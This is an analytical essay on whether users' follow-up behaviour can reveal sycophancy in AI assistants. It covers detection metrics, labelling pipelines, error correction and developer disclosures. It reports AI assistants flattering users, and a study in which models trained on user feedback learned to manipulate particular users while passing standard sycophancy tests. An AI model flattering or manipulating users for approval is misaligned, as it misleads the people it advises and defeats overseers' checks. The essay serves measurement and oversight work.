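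The most common response, at 38%, was to spell out the request more fully. In 34% of cases (164), the person did not try again to fix the problem, and some ended the conversation. The researchers recorded only seven changes of topic or task. Some of these were small, such as when a person settled for information from 2021 because ChatGPT had nothing newer. The researchers may also have missed some real changes of subject, because a person who gave up and asked about something else could have been counted as making no further attempt.

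People who knew less about language models gave up more often (39% of cases, against 31% for those who knew more). Counting silence as a sign of dissatisfaction might therefore identify some inexperienced users who don't complain. But these participants all knew they disliked the answer, unlike a successfully flattered user. The researchers listed sycophancy as a possible cause of dissatisfaction but grouped it with other faults of accuracy and tone, so their counts don't show how people responded to sycophancy in particular.

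Silence is also common after good answers. In *MonitrLLM* (2026), participants reported whether their own conversations with AI models had failed. Of these conversations, 38.5% ended after a single exchange. Participants reported failure in 12% of those, compared with 30% of conversations with follow-up messages. Most of the single-exchange conversations had no reported failure, but these rates imply that they contained about a fifth of all reported failures.

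The share of people who leave also depends on what they wanted. About 31% of planning and advice conversations ended after one exchange, compared with 69% of brainstorming conversations. If more people start using an assistant to brainstorm, a larger share of conversations will end that early even if the answers stay the same.

We usually don't know what people do outside the chat. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026) examined 67 cases in which people asked an AI for help buying something. In 49 of them, the user sent no relevant later message. Among the other 18, one person rejected the suggested accommodation because of its cost and distance, and nobody said they had bought anything or given up on buying. The researchers warn against reading this as a purchase rate of zero, because they could not observe what any of the 67 people eventually did.

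Even a longer silence is weak evidence of dissatisfaction without a comparison. *What sentiment analysis can't see* (2026), a study of 70,000 customer-support conversations, reports that 56% to 61% of customers classed as satisfied went inactive afterwards. The researchers call this measure "suggestive only". Someone whose problem is solved has no reason to come back to customer support, and the same may be true of someone who has asked an assistant for advice.

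### Can software find dissatisfaction in the next message?

OpenAI has used users' follow-up messages to estimate satisfaction. Saito and colleagues tested how well this works on 824 user messages from 107 conversations in the English part of Kim and colleagues' data. They counted a message as dissatisfied if it came directly after an answer the user had marked as disliked, regardless of the message's content. By that rule, 147 messages (17.8%) were dissatisfied.

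Users supplied these labels themselves, which matters because outside readers often misjudge what a writer felt. But Saito and colleagues removed 50 of the 157 English conversations because the user had left right after a disliked answer, so their results apply to changes of topic and other replies, not to users who left without replying.

They measured each detector by its area under the precision–recall curve, or AUPRC. A detector gives each message a score, and the developer decides how high a score must be before flagging the message. A strict threshold usually produces few flags, most of them correct, while a looser one catches more of the dissatisfied messages along with more false alarms. AUPRC summarises all the possible thresholds in one number:

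$$\text{AUPRC} \approx \sum_k (R_k - R_{k-1})\,P_k,$$

where $P_k$ and $R_k$ are the precision and recall after flagging the $k$ highest-scoring messages. Suppose that two of ten messages are dissatisfied and the detector ranks them first and fifth. Precision is 1/1 on reaching the top one and 2/5 on reaching the other, so the AUPRC is the average of 1 and 0.4, or 70%. A perfect detector scores 100%. Over a long list, random scores give roughly the base rate, which here is 17.8%.

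| Detector | Assistant's answer only | User's message only | Both | User's previous and current messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small, a small model trained on the labelled messages | 32.0% | 33.1% | 33.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.1, given instructions but no examples | 20.3% | 25.9% | 19.9% | 23.7% |
| Local outlier factor, which looks for unusual messages | 26.2% | 20.0% | 27.5% | 32.8% |

The best detectors reached about 33%, clearly better than chance but far from reliable. BERT-small did almost as well with the assistant's answer alone as with the user's reaction to it. The one-point difference is not evidence that the reaction added anything, because scores varied by several points depending on how the researchers divided the data. The exact figures need caution because there were only 824 messages, and some from the same conversation appeared in both the training and test sets.

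GPT-5.1 got more information from the user's message than from the answer. But it had to reply yes or no, and AUPRC favours detectors that can rank messages by degree. Newer models may also do better.

The 17.8% is also much higher than a developer should expect in ordinary logs, because participants submitted only conversations that had gone wrong somewhere. Suppose a third of the messages a detector flags in this dataset did follow a disliked answer. If only 5% of messages in ordinary use followed one, about 11% of the same detector's flags would be correct.

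### When an ordinary new request looks like dissatisfaction

GPT-5.1 did worse at detecting dissatisfaction when it saw the assistant's answer with the user's message than when it saw the message alone. An example from Saito and colleagues may explain why. The assistant had described how to write a search function, and the user replied with only the name of another function, `displaySearchResults(results)`. The GPT-based detectors flagged this reply as dissatisfaction when they also saw the answer, although the user had not marked the answer as disliked. The researchers think the detectors may have mistaken the abrupt change of topic for a complaint.

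The programmer in this example stayed on the same subject. Someone who asks about resigning and then about soup makes a much larger jump, and a detector that treats a poor fit between messages as evidence of dissatisfaction would presumably flag it with more confidence. But people use one chat for unrelated tasks, so large jumps may often be unrelated to dissatisfaction.

Zhao and colleagues limit how much an abrupt topic shift counts in their system at Amazon. They weight each sign of dissatisfaction by its reliability and multiply the weight by the detector's confidence:

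$$c = \max_s\, w_s \cdot \text{conf}_s.$$

Explicit signs have a weight of 1, and implicit signs have a weight of 0.8 or 0.5. The system investigates a session if $c$ reaches 0.7 or if the session contains any explicit sign. A topic shift with a weight of 0.5 could never trigger an investigation alone. With a weight of 0.8, it could do so only if the detector were at least 87.5% confident.

By contrast, an abrupt end to a session automatically triggers an investigation, because Zhao and colleagues class it as an explicit signal. This may suit their system, whose other warning signs include database errors and timeouts, because a user who leaves abruptly has probably not finished the task. It would work badly for personal advice, because a conversation like Dana's has no obvious end and the software can't tell whether she left early.

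Voice assistants have a similar advantage. In *A Scalable Framework for Learning From Implicit User Feedback*, Park, Li and colleagues (2020) list interrupting, cancelling and abandoning a request as signs of dissatisfaction with Amazon's Alexa, though they note that such feedback is noisy. If someone asks for a song and cuts it off after two seconds, Alexa has probably played the wrong one. But Dana could stop reading her assistant's answer just as quickly because it had told her what she hoped to hear.

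### Comparing a message with the user's previous one

A change in how someone writes may reveal more than a change of topic. Saito and colleagues tested this with anomaly detection. The software converts each message into numbers that partly capture its meaning and style, then looks for messages unlike the rest. Local outlier factor, the method in the table, checks whether a message lies in a sparser region than its neighbours.

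When one anomaly detector used OpenAI's software to convert the messages, its score rose from 20.0% with the current message alone to 32.8% with the user's previous message added. Three other anomaly detectors using the same conversion improved by 4 to 10 points. The models that sorted messages directly into satisfied and dissatisfied did not improve, and some did worse.

The dissatisfied messages that became easier to detect were short, averaging about 10 words compared with 28 for those that every version of the method caught. They also differed more in style from what the user had written before. One person asked for an Instagram bio for an Apple Watch shop and then replied "SHORTER". That word reveals little by itself, but it makes sense as a reaction when the software also has the original request.

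The same approach misses people who express dissatisfaction by repeating themselves. One user asked for "10 more" unusual uses for a brick, disliked the answer, and then asked for "5 more". The two messages were nearly identical in style, so the anomaly detector gave the second one a low score.

The gain from the previous message also did not appear in Polish, Spanish or Japanese. Those samples had only 20, 6 and 26 conversations, too few to tell whether the difference comes from language or chance. In one Japanese conversation, a user corrected the assistant with "No, that's the one currently airing on terrestrial television" but did not report being dissatisfied.

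A developer could check whether Dana followed her long, emotional message with a curt one. "ok. lentil soup recipe?" might mean that the congratulations had disappointed her, but it might also be how she normally asks for recipes. The developer would need to compare it with her other recipe requests as well as with the previous message.

### Other research on follow-up messages

Most work on implicit feedback looks for comments on the answer, so it leaves out changes of topic. In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) sorted feedback into five types: repeating or rephrasing a request, pointing out an error and correcting it, pointing out an error without correcting it, asking for clarification, and praise. They read 223 usable conversations and found 101 pieces of feedback in 77 of them. Only nine were praise, perhaps because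 users get a better answer by correcting an assistant but not by thanking it.

An earlier scheme had a sixth type, in which the user ignores an error and continues. Don-Yehiya and colleagues dropped it because continuing is informative only if someone already knows that the answer contained an error. The same is true of flattery. Dana's request for soup could be a reaction to bad advice only if the advice was bad, and finding that out requires judging the assistant's reply.

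Their language model found 58 of the 101 pieces of feedback, but it flagged 134 in total, so its precision was 43%. Many of the false alarms were debatable. In one conversation, the assistant explained how it worked and the user asked, "Can I make you on my own computer?" The model classified this as a request for clarification, but the human reader considered it a new question. A developer counting changes of topic would face the same ambiguity, because an apparent change of topic might be a request for clarification.

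Liu and colleagues labelled every user message after the opening one and found that feedback made up more than half of the messages later in conversations. When GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, looked for feedback in these full conversations, 61% of the messages it flagged were feedback, and it caught 36% of all the feedback. The 61% is less impressive than it looks, since flagging every later message would also have been right more than half the time.

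Liu and colleagues also tested whether such feedback could improve a model. They had a stronger model rewrite answers that users had criticised, taking the criticism into account, and trained smaller models on the results. This helped on short test questions but not on longer, harder ones, where training on answers rewritten without the feedback worked better. They also found that some praise came from users who had talked a model into a harmful task, so a developer who rewarded whatever people praised would reinforce that behaviour.

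*Using LLMs to Investigate Correlations of Conversational Follow-up Queries with User Satisfaction* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to addressing what a change of subject means. The researchers studied Cue:, a conversational search engine from the South Korean company Naver. They identified seven motives for a follow-up message and eleven kinds of action, then had GPT-4 apply these 18 labels to 2,061 real exchanges. GPT-4 matched human labels about 73% of the time.

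Satisfaction was lower when users reworded their request, removed or replaced a condition, or criticised the answer. The researchers also tracked requests for unrelated information, but these did not stand out as a sign of low satisfaction. Eight trained evaluators, not the users, rated satisfaction, so an evaluator who liked a flattering answer would have scored it well. The researchers also removed exchanges in which the search engine had failed completely, which may have been the most likely to make people give up.

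### A test of topic change as a sign of flattery

None of these studies compares what people do after flattery with what they do after deserved agreement. Noshin and colleagues come closest. They collected Reddit users' descriptions of why they stopped asking ChatGPT for personal advice, but not the conversations themselves. A developer with access to conversation logs could make this comparison.

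The developer would start with guidance conversations in which the assistant agreed with the user. Human readers would label each agreement as flattering or deserved. They would see the conversation only up to that reply, so the user's reaction could not influence them. Agreeing with Dana, who has two months of savings, would count as flattering, while agreeing with someone who has a signed job offer would count as deserved. The two groups should be similar in subject and length, and also in time of day, because people may leave more often late at night.

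Other readers would then label whether the user continued the subject, closed it with thanks, changed it without comment, or sent nothing for a day. They would see the user's messages but not the assistant's reply, so that excessive praise in the reply could not lead them to mistake an ordinary change of topic for dissatisfaction. The study would compare how often each reaction occurs in each group.

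To learn why people moved on, the developer would have to ask some of them. *Bsmooth* (2016) describes a similar problem in a search tool that asked people which meaning of a word they intended. When someone accepted the default, the researchers couldn't tell whether the person was satisfied or indifferent. They could observe the abandonment rate, $\alpha$, but not the share due to indifference, $\ell$, so they estimated $\ell$ from explicit answers and calculated the satisfied share as $\alpha(1-\ell)$. If 10% of users changed the subject and a survey found that 30% of those were unconvinced, then 3% of all users moved on unconvinced and 7% moved on for other reasons. The survey would still count successfully flattered users as satisfied, so the test also needs readers to judge the replies.

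The test would need a lot of conversations. Suppose that 10% of users change the subject after deserved agreement and 12% after flattery. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group would need about

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[0.10(0.90)+0.12(0.88)]}{(0.02)^2} \approx 3{,}800$$

conversations. If 9% of guidance conversations are sycophantic, as Anthropic found, collecting 3,800 of them would take about 42,000 guidance conversations, slightly more than the 38,000 in Anthropic's study.

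Even a clear result might help little in judging a single conversation. With these invented rates, learning that a user had changed the subject would raise the chance that the reply was flattering from 9% to only 10.6%.

Flattery could also lead to fewer changes of topic. *WildFeedback* (2024), which sorts follow-up messages by satisfaction, counts sharing more personal details as a sign that a user is pleased. If flattery encourages people to confide, Dana might keep describing her pottery instead of changing the subject.

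## How do developers combine user reactions into a measurement?

Developers turn user reactions into a rate by having language models label a sample of conversations. Some labels describe the user's reaction, and others, from response classifiers, describe the assistant's reply. OpenAI has published results of both kinds for ChatGPT.

### Choosing what to count

Anthropic's study of personal guidance counted one conversation per user. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used one user message from each of 1.1 million conversations, according to the summary on Solveo's company blog, *How People Actually Use ChatGPT?*

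Counting conversations and counting users can give very different results when a few people account for much of the flattery. Suppose ten people each have 100 flattering conversations and 1,000 people each have one ordinary conversation. Half of the conversations are flattering, but only about 1% of the users have received any flattery. The first figure measures how the assistant behaves, and the second how many people that behaviour reaches.

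The developer must also decide how much of a conversation to show the labelling model. David Deming, a Harvard economist and co-author of the ChatGPT paper, wrote in his newsletter forklightning that many people use ChatGPT in one never-ending conversation that jumps between topics. The team therefore had GPT-5 label individual messages, with the ten preceding messages as context. If Dana kept everything in one chat and reported regret six weeks later, those ten messages would probably not include the advice that caused it.

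The ChatGPT study left out people who had opted out of training, people under 18, logged-out users, banned accounts and deleted conversations. These limits are sensible, but someone who feels foolish about a flattering exchange may well delete it, which would remove it from the sample.

### From a cheap filter to a written rubric

Filtering conversations with a small model first saves most of the cost of labelling. Suppose a strong model costs one cent per conversation and a small one costs a twentieth of a cent. Labelling a million conversations with the strong model alone costs $10,000. If the small model first discards 93% of them, as the one Sharma and colleagues used did, the total falls to $1,200, with $500 for the small model and $700 for the strong one.

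The saving leads to more missed cases, because both the filter and the strong model miss some. That filter wrongly discarded about 12% of the relevant cases. If the strong model then recognised 80% of the remainder, the developer would find $0.88 \times 0.80$, or about 70%, of all relevant cases.

The strong model works from written criteria. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) includes a typical prompt, which contains a conversation and two numbered lists, one of signs of satisfaction and one of signs of dissatisfaction. The model returns the numbers of the signs it found, a verdict, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a one-sentence reason. Developers can use the numbered signs to see which complaint is causing a rise in dissatisfaction.

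Small details of the criteria can skew the result. Nam and colleagues labelled programmers' messages as satisfied, unsatisfied or impossible to judge. They counted thanks as satisfied, corrections as unsatisfied and unrelated questions as impossible to judge. Under these criteria, a user who next asked for a soup recipe would give the developer no evidence about the previous answer.

Their rules also treated an apology in the assistant's next reply as strong evidence that the user was dissatisfied. When a user writes only "Are you sure?", the rule points towards dissatisfaction if the assistant apologises and changes its answer, but doesn't apply if the assistant calmly explains why it was right. An update that made the assistant give in less often could therefore make users look more satisfied even if they typed the same words.

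### Grouping, checking and splitting the results

Written criteria cover only the patterns their writers thought of. To discover others, a developer can group anonymised summaries of the flagged conversations. Sharma and colleagues used this method to find people who regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted.

Privacy rules can hide small groups, however. When Deming's team compared what people in different occupations used ChatGPT for, it left any cell with too few observations blank. The earlier estimate was that about 13 of 10,000 guidance conversations would contain a visible reaction to flattery. Spread over the nine subject areas in Anthropic's study, that is one or two each, and a similar rule would hide them all.

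To check the labels, people have to read some conversations, which requires permission. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its grader, revised the grading prompts several times and checked a small subset of the grades by hand, reading only conversations that users had shared by pressing a feedback button. The grader could be less accurate on conversations from people who never press the button. The ChatGPT researchers avoided reading messages from OpenAI's users by testing their prompts on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, but WildChat's users may differ from ChatGPT's.

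The developer can then split the rate by topic, language, plan and model version. OpenAI publishes recurring usage figures split by topic and plan, and Anthropic split its sycophancy rate by subject. Each split leaves fewer conversations in each group, which makes the rates less precise. A 9% rate has a margin of error of about 0.3 points when measured on 38,000 conversations, but about 2.8 points when measured on 400. In a language with only 400 conversations, the developer could detect a doubling of flattery but not a rise from 9% to 11%.

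### Judging ChatGPT's answers by what users write next

Chatterji and colleagues estimated how satisfied ChatGPT users were by having GPT-5 label each exchange Good, Bad or Unknown based on the user's next message. Good exchanges were about three times as common as Bad ones in late 2024 and more than four times as common by July 2025. Solveo's summary also gives the ratios for the highest- and lowest-scoring topics.

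| Group of messages | Good exchanges per Bad one | Good as a share of Good and Bad |
|---|---|---|
| Self-expression | Over 7 | Over 87% |
| All topics, July 2025 | Over 4 | Over 80% |
| All topics, late 2024 | About 3 | About 75% |
| Technical help | 2.7 | 73% |
| Multimedia, such as making images | 1.7 | 63% |

Better answers could explain the improvement over time, but so could a change in what people ask. According to eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document* (2025), technical help fell from 12% to 5% of usage in a year, while multimedia rose from 2% to over 7%. Both topics score badly, so these shifts would have pushed the overall ratio in opposite directions.

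The labels themselves are shaky. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a blog post about the paper's methods, reports that the researchers validated their prompts on 149 WildChat conversations and that the people labelling them barely agreed about interaction quality. Their agreement was $\kappa = 0.13$, compared with 0.46 for conversation topic. The statistic corrects for lucky matches:

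$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is how often the labellers agreed and $p_e$ is how often they would have agreed by chance. If chance alone would produce 40% agreement, a $\kappa$ of 0.13 means that they agreed about 48% of the time. The people who labelled programmers' messages for Nam and colleagues reached 0.72, perhaps because a programmer whose code has failed usually says so.

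Random labels would give every topic roughly the same ratio, so a spread from 1.7 to over 7 suggests that GPT-5's labels reflect a real difference between topics. That difference could be in satisfaction, or just in how warmly people write about each subject. Human readers agree so rarely that their labels aren't a reliable way to tell which. Labeling more messages doesn't help, because it reduces random error but not consistent error.

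Thumbs ratings provided another check on the automated labels. The trade publication PPC Land's *ChatGPT usage reaches 700 million users as personal applications dominate platform growth* reports that the two correlated, but not how strongly. eDiscovery Today adds that messages asking for information or advice did better on both measures than requests to produce something. The agreement between them does little to show that either measure detects flattery, because Marcus would press thumbs-up on the answer that let him deduct all his rent and would also write a cheerful next message.

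### Could flattery explain why self-expression scored best?

The self-expression category covers greetings, relationships and personal reflection, and games and role play. Anthropic found far more flattery in Claude's relationship conversations than in its guidance conversations overall, so flattery is a plausible explanation. But there are other possible explanations, since greetings are easy to answer well and role-playing games usually involve no facts for the assistant to get wrong.

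By a rough calculation, flattery could account for part of the lead. Suppose a quarter of the replies in this category were flattering, which is Claude's rate for relationship advice, and that those replies got 12 Good labels for every Bad one while the rest got 6. The combined ratio would be about 6.9. Without flattery, it would be 6, still well above the overall ratio of just over 4. Flattery would have to be much more common, or please people much more, to explain the whole gap.

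OpenAI could test this directly by using a classifier to label the same replies as flattering or honest, then comparing the messages users sent next. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* describes requests for information or advice as "highly rated" and concludes that people value ChatGPT most as an adviser. The test would affect how to read these headline results, because people may value an adviser partly for agreeing with them.

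### Measuring the replies instead

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a measure of sycophancy that does not depend on users' reactions. OpenAI randomly sampled the assistant's responses in early A/B tests, which give the new model to randomly chosen users, and estimated what share were sycophantic. Compared with the latest version of GPT-4o, the main GPT-5 chat model's rate was 69% lower among free users and 75% lower among paying users.

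Dana's conversation shows how the two approaches can disagree. In these invented cases, each measurement works exactly as its designers intended.

| Assistant's reply | Dana's next message | Label from her message | Label from the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congratulates her on resigning | "Thank you! Draft the letter" | Good | Flattering |
| Congratulates her on resigning | "Lentil soup recipe?" | Unknown | Flattering |
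| Asks about her savings | "You don't understand my life" | Bad | Not flattering |
| Asks about her savings | "Oh. I hadn't thought about rent" | Good | Not flattering |

If an update replaced the second kind of reply with congratulations, satisfaction and flattery would both rise, and only the labels in the last column would show the problem.

OpenAI also ran an offline evaluation, which scores each model's responses to a fixed set of messages that resemble real traffic and could elicit a bad answer. Lower scores are better. GPT-4o scored 0.145, the main GPT-5 chat model 0.052 and the slower GPT-5 reasoning model 0.040. The chat model's score was 64% below GPT-4o's, close to the drop on real traffic. This agreement is reassuring because a model could improve on a fixed set of messages without improving elsewhere. OpenAI called the real-traffic figures preliminary.

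### Three uses for the results

The simplest use is monitoring, in which the developer tracks the rate of each reaction and investigates when one changes. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came to do, and that it also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly. Return visits would be a poor warning sign of flattery, because people in experiments by Cheng and colleagues were more inclined to return to a bot that endorsed them.

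Developers also build tests from conversations that users have shared. To compare Claude Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.6, Anthropic used its privacy-preserving tool to find guidance conversations shared through the feedback button in which earlier Claude models had been sycophantic. It then gave the new model part of each conversation as if the model had written the earlier replies, a technique called prefilling. Claude tends to stay consistent within a conversation, so the earlier flattery makes further flattery more likely.

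A test built from a model's past failures can exaggerate progress. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of flattering the user in each of 1,000 conversations. The developer saves the 500 or so in which it does and runs the same model on them again. It now flatters the user in about 250, so flattery appears to have halved even though the model hasn't changed. The developer can avoid this by having the old and new models both write fresh replies to the same conversations, preferably ones taken from a third model. Anthropic graded fresh replies from each model it compared.

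A thumbs-up or a thumbs-down shares the conversation with the developer, so the test set can include conversations from users who liked being flattered as well as from those who complained. It leaves out everyone who never rates an answer. The rates are useful for comparing models but do not measure how often flattery occurs in ordinary use.

The third use is training. For GPT-5, OpenAI scored the sycophancy of responses to conversations representative of real use, and used the scores as a reward signal. OpenAI also uses user reactions to train the router, which chooses which ChatGPT model answers a question. According to the system card, the router learns from when users switch models, which responses they prefer and how often answers are correct. If people switched away from a model because it disagreed with them, the router could learn to send similar questions to a more agreeable one,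 though OpenAI has not reported this happening.

### Why a signal used in training stops being an independent check

A measurement is useful as a check only if it can show when the assistant gets worse. Training on a signal raises it by design, so a higher score afterwards no longer shows that the answers are better.

A simple model shows how much flattery can slip in. Let a user's reaction to a reply be $S = Q + F$, where $Q$ is how useful the reply is and $F$ is how much it flatters. Suppose that the two vary independently along bell curves and that flattery accounts for only a fifth of the variation in reactions. A system writes 20 replies and keeps the one with the highest $S$. On average, the winner's reaction score is 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The flattery in it, measured from its own average, is

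$$\mathbb{E}[F \mid S] = \frac{\sigma_F^2}{\sigma_F^2 + \sigma_Q^2}\,S = 0.2 \times 1.87 \approx 0.37.$$

Since $F$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.2} \approx 0.45$, flattery has risen by about 0.8 standard deviations. The chosen reply is typically more flattering than roughly 80% of the candidates. Usefulness has also risen, which benefits users, but the developer sees only the combined score.

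Pang, Roller and colleagues at Meta and New York University tried this kind of selection on real reactions in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023). They used 3.1 million replies by BlenderBot, Meta's public social chatbot, along with what people wrote back. Users had agreed to the release of their conversations and could rate messages with a thumbs up or down, as *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) describes, but Pang and colleagues ignored the ratings. They trained separate classifiers to predict whether the user would respond to a reply at all, respond at length or respond joyfully. For each new message, BlenderBot wrote 20 candidate replies, and the system used the one that a classifier scored highest.

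Paid judges compared the chosen replies with the ordinary bot's, and GPT-3.5 labelled the replies' faults. The win rate below is the percentage of comparisons the chosen reply won minus the percentage it lost.

| What the classifier favoured | Win rate | Controversial | Unfriendly | Insincere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bot, no selection | – | 17.0% | 9.0% | 20.0% |
| Any response from the user | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% | 21.0% |
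| A response of 20 words or more | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% | 20.0% |
| A joyful response of 5 words or more | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% | 22.5% |

Choosing replies that kept people talking produced more controversial and unfriendly messages, possibly because provoked users answer back. If Meta had deployed that version and tracked only the number of responses, it might have judged it a success. Aiming for joy halved the controversial replies, though the researchers note that avoiding controversy can also mean avoiding serious subjects. Dana would also have responded joyfully to congratulations. The study did not measure flattery, and its closest category, insincerity, hardly changed.

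Newer research also suggests that tests designed to find the damage can miss it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users. As their reward rose, the models learned to manipulate particular users to get positive feedback. Yet these models often did not score much higher than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

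Targeting would explain why such tests can miss the problem. If an assistant flattered only the 2% of users whose messages suggest they badly want approval, a fixed set of 500 neutral questions would show no flattery, and a random sample of real replies would show a rate of just 2%. The experiments used simulated people, so they do not show how often this happens in commercial products, but they are a reason to examine the most vulnerable users separately.

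*Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs* (2025) proposes a reward that estimates satisfaction from the shape of a conversation, such as whether the assistant's replies drift away from what the user keeps asking. Satisfaction fell most when a user's consistent requests met increasingly irrelevant replies, and peaked when a poor start led into a very stable exchange. The method is attractive for privacy because it uses geometric measurements of the conversation. However, rewarding stability might favour an assistant that never raises an awkward objection.

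Response classifiers can lose their independence in the same way. If OpenAI's training penalised praise more reliably than missing caveats, GPT-5 could have learned to stop overpraising while still leaving out Dana's savings, and the same scorer would have shown a large improvement. Nothing in the system card suggests that this happened, but checking would require a separate grader or human readers.

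A user reaction held back from training is a useful check only if flattery affects it differently from the reaction used in training. A developer who trains on thumbs ratings and monitors cheerful follow-up messages learns little, because flattery raises both. Complaints of over-agreement or outcomes from outside the chat would be better checks. In a study with OpenAI, the MIT Media Lab followed nearly 1,000 people using ChatGPT over four weeks and asked about loneliness, contact with other people and dependence on the chatbot. Those answers are still self-reports, but the assistant is not rewarded for improving them.

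### What developers have not disclosed

OpenAI reported 69% and 75% reductions in sycophancy without giving the underlying rates. If 10% of GPT-4o's responses to free users were sycophantic, a 69% reduction would leave 3.1%; if 1% were, it would leave 0.31%. ChatGPT users were sending about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, so at one reply per message, those remaining rates would mean roughly 78 million or 8 million flattering replies a day.

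The system card's account of sycophancy also omits the scoring criteria, the number of responses sampled and any margin of error. It does not say whether the scorer that supplied the training reward also produced the published results, or how much weight the router gives to users' preferences.

Anthropic has disclosed more, including its overall rate, the behaviours its classifier looked for and the model that did the grading. It says in its post that staff checked some grades by hand, but it doesn't report how often they agreed with the grader. Neither the post nor the system card gives sycophancy rates by language, so outsiders might not notice if the classifier works badly in languages other than English.

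Neither company appears to have published how its users react to the replies that its own classifier marks as flattering. A table comparing how often those replies and honest ones drew a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down, an objection or no response would replace most of the percentages that outsiders must invent to estimate what user reactions can detect.

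## How many false alarms and misses do these signals produce?

No company has published how well user reactions detect flattery, so any estimate has to combine published rates with assumptions. Regret reports and pushback have enough published figures to make an estimate worthwhile. Regret reports are so rare that false alarms can easily outnumber them. Pushback is common, but most of it is unrelated to flattery, and most flattering answers get no pushback.

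### Searching a million conversations for regret

Sharma and colleagues found regretted actions in 0.018% of conversations, or 180 per million. Suppose a detector catches 90% of these but also wrongly flags 0.1% of all other conversations, perhaps because the user is writing a novel about regret or regrets a decision the assistant had no part in.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
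| Real regret reports | 162 | 18 | 180 |
| Other conversations | 1,000 | 998,820 | 999,820 |

The detector flags 1,162 conversations, and 162 of them are real reports, so its precision is about 14%. That is nearly 800 times the precision of picking conversations at random, but it still means about six false alarms for every real report.

Social media companies have the same problem with rare content. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views going to posts that break its rules. If that share is 0.1% and the labelling model wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else, about half of its flags are false. Pinterest therefore tunes its model mainly to reduce false alarms, while keeping recall above a set level. Regret reports are less than a fifth as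 common as the violations in that example.

The 0.1% error rate is an assumption, and the rate for Sharma and colleagues must be lower. They flagged only about 270 of 1.5 million conversations, so they cannot have wrongly flagged more than 0.018%. They argue that an error-prone classifier would have produced many more spurious detections. That is reasonable, but if their system wrongly flagged just one conversation in 11,000, about half of the 270 would be false alarms.

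Filtering the conversations first can greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose a cheap model keeps 7% of the million conversations, including 88% of the real regret reports, roughly as the filter used by Sharma and colleagues did for risky conversations. The detector then reads 70,000 conversations, finds 143 real reports and raises about 70 false alarms. Its precision rises from 14% to 67%, while overall recall falls from 90% to 79%. The actual gain in precision would probably be smaller, because the filter keeps the conversations that most resemble regret reports, and the detector is more likely to misjudge those.

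### Recovering the true rate from the flagged rate

A developer who knows how often the detector errs can correct for it. Let $\theta$ be the true rate, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false-alarm rate, meaning the share of other conversations that the detector wrongly flags. The flagged rate $p$ combines real cases and false alarms:

$$p = r\theta + f(1-\theta), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta = \frac{p-f}{r-f}.$$

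Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for AI models that judge text. In the example, $p$ is 0.1162%, so the formula gives $(0.001162-0.001)/(0.9-0.001) \approx 0.00018$, which is the correct 0.018%.

The formula takes the difference between two small, nearly equal numbers, so a tiny error in $f$ can make the result badly wrong. In the table below, the true rate stays at 0.018% and the developer always assumes a false-alarm rate of 0.10%, but the actual false-alarm rate varies.

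| Actual false-alarm rate | Flagged per million | Regret rate the formula gives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08% | 962 | −0.004% |
| 0.09% | 1,062 | 0.007% |
| 0.10% | 1,162 | 0.018% |
| 0.11% | 1,262 | 0.029% |
| 0.12% | 1,362 | 0.040% |

One extra false alarm per 10,000 conversations makes regret appear to rise by about 60%, and two fewer make the estimated rate negative, which is impossible. A change in recall affects the estimate much less. If recall fell from 90% to 80% without the developer noticing, the formula would give 0.016%.

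A drift this small could easily happen when a developer replaces the detector's underlying model, or when a new assistant draws different kinds of conversation. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), reusing one correction for several assistants assumes that the judging model's errors do not change between them. A developer who compares regret before and after an update makes the same assumption. For this reason, when Pinterest sees a sudden rise, its staff label the same sample again and have experts check the most influential cases before accepting that anything has changed.

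To measure $f$ precisely enough to prevent this, to within 0.01 percentage points, people would have to read about 380,000 ordinary conversations. They could instead read just the 1,162 flagged ones, count the 162 real reports and divide by the recall, which gives 180 without using $f$. The developer still needs to know the recall, which is hard to measure because the 18 missed reports are scattered among almost a million unflagged conversations.

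A study of car crashes shows how careful checking can estimate both false alarms and misses. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Counting the Uncounted*, searched five million Texas police reports for crashes involving someone pregnant, which occurred in about one report in 900. A keyword search flagged 6,840 reports, and an AI model confirmed 5,333 of them. The model also read about 500,000 of the unflagged reports to estimate how many the search had missed, and people checked a sample of its decisions. The corrected total was 5,467 (95% interval 5,306 to 5,577).

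Yet these reports covered at most about 3% of the pregnant drivers the researchers expected from birth records. Police mostly mentioned a pregnancy when the driver was hurt. The correction recovered only the number of pregnancies that officers wrote down. Similarly, a perfect correction for regret reports would give the number of users who told the assistant about their regret, not the number who felt it.

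A flagged rate of zero isn't reassuring either. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined an AI judge that caught only about a fifth of the kinds of defect in the work of agents handling transactions. In one case the judge flagged nothing, and the paper concludes that the true rate could not be bounded without human labels.

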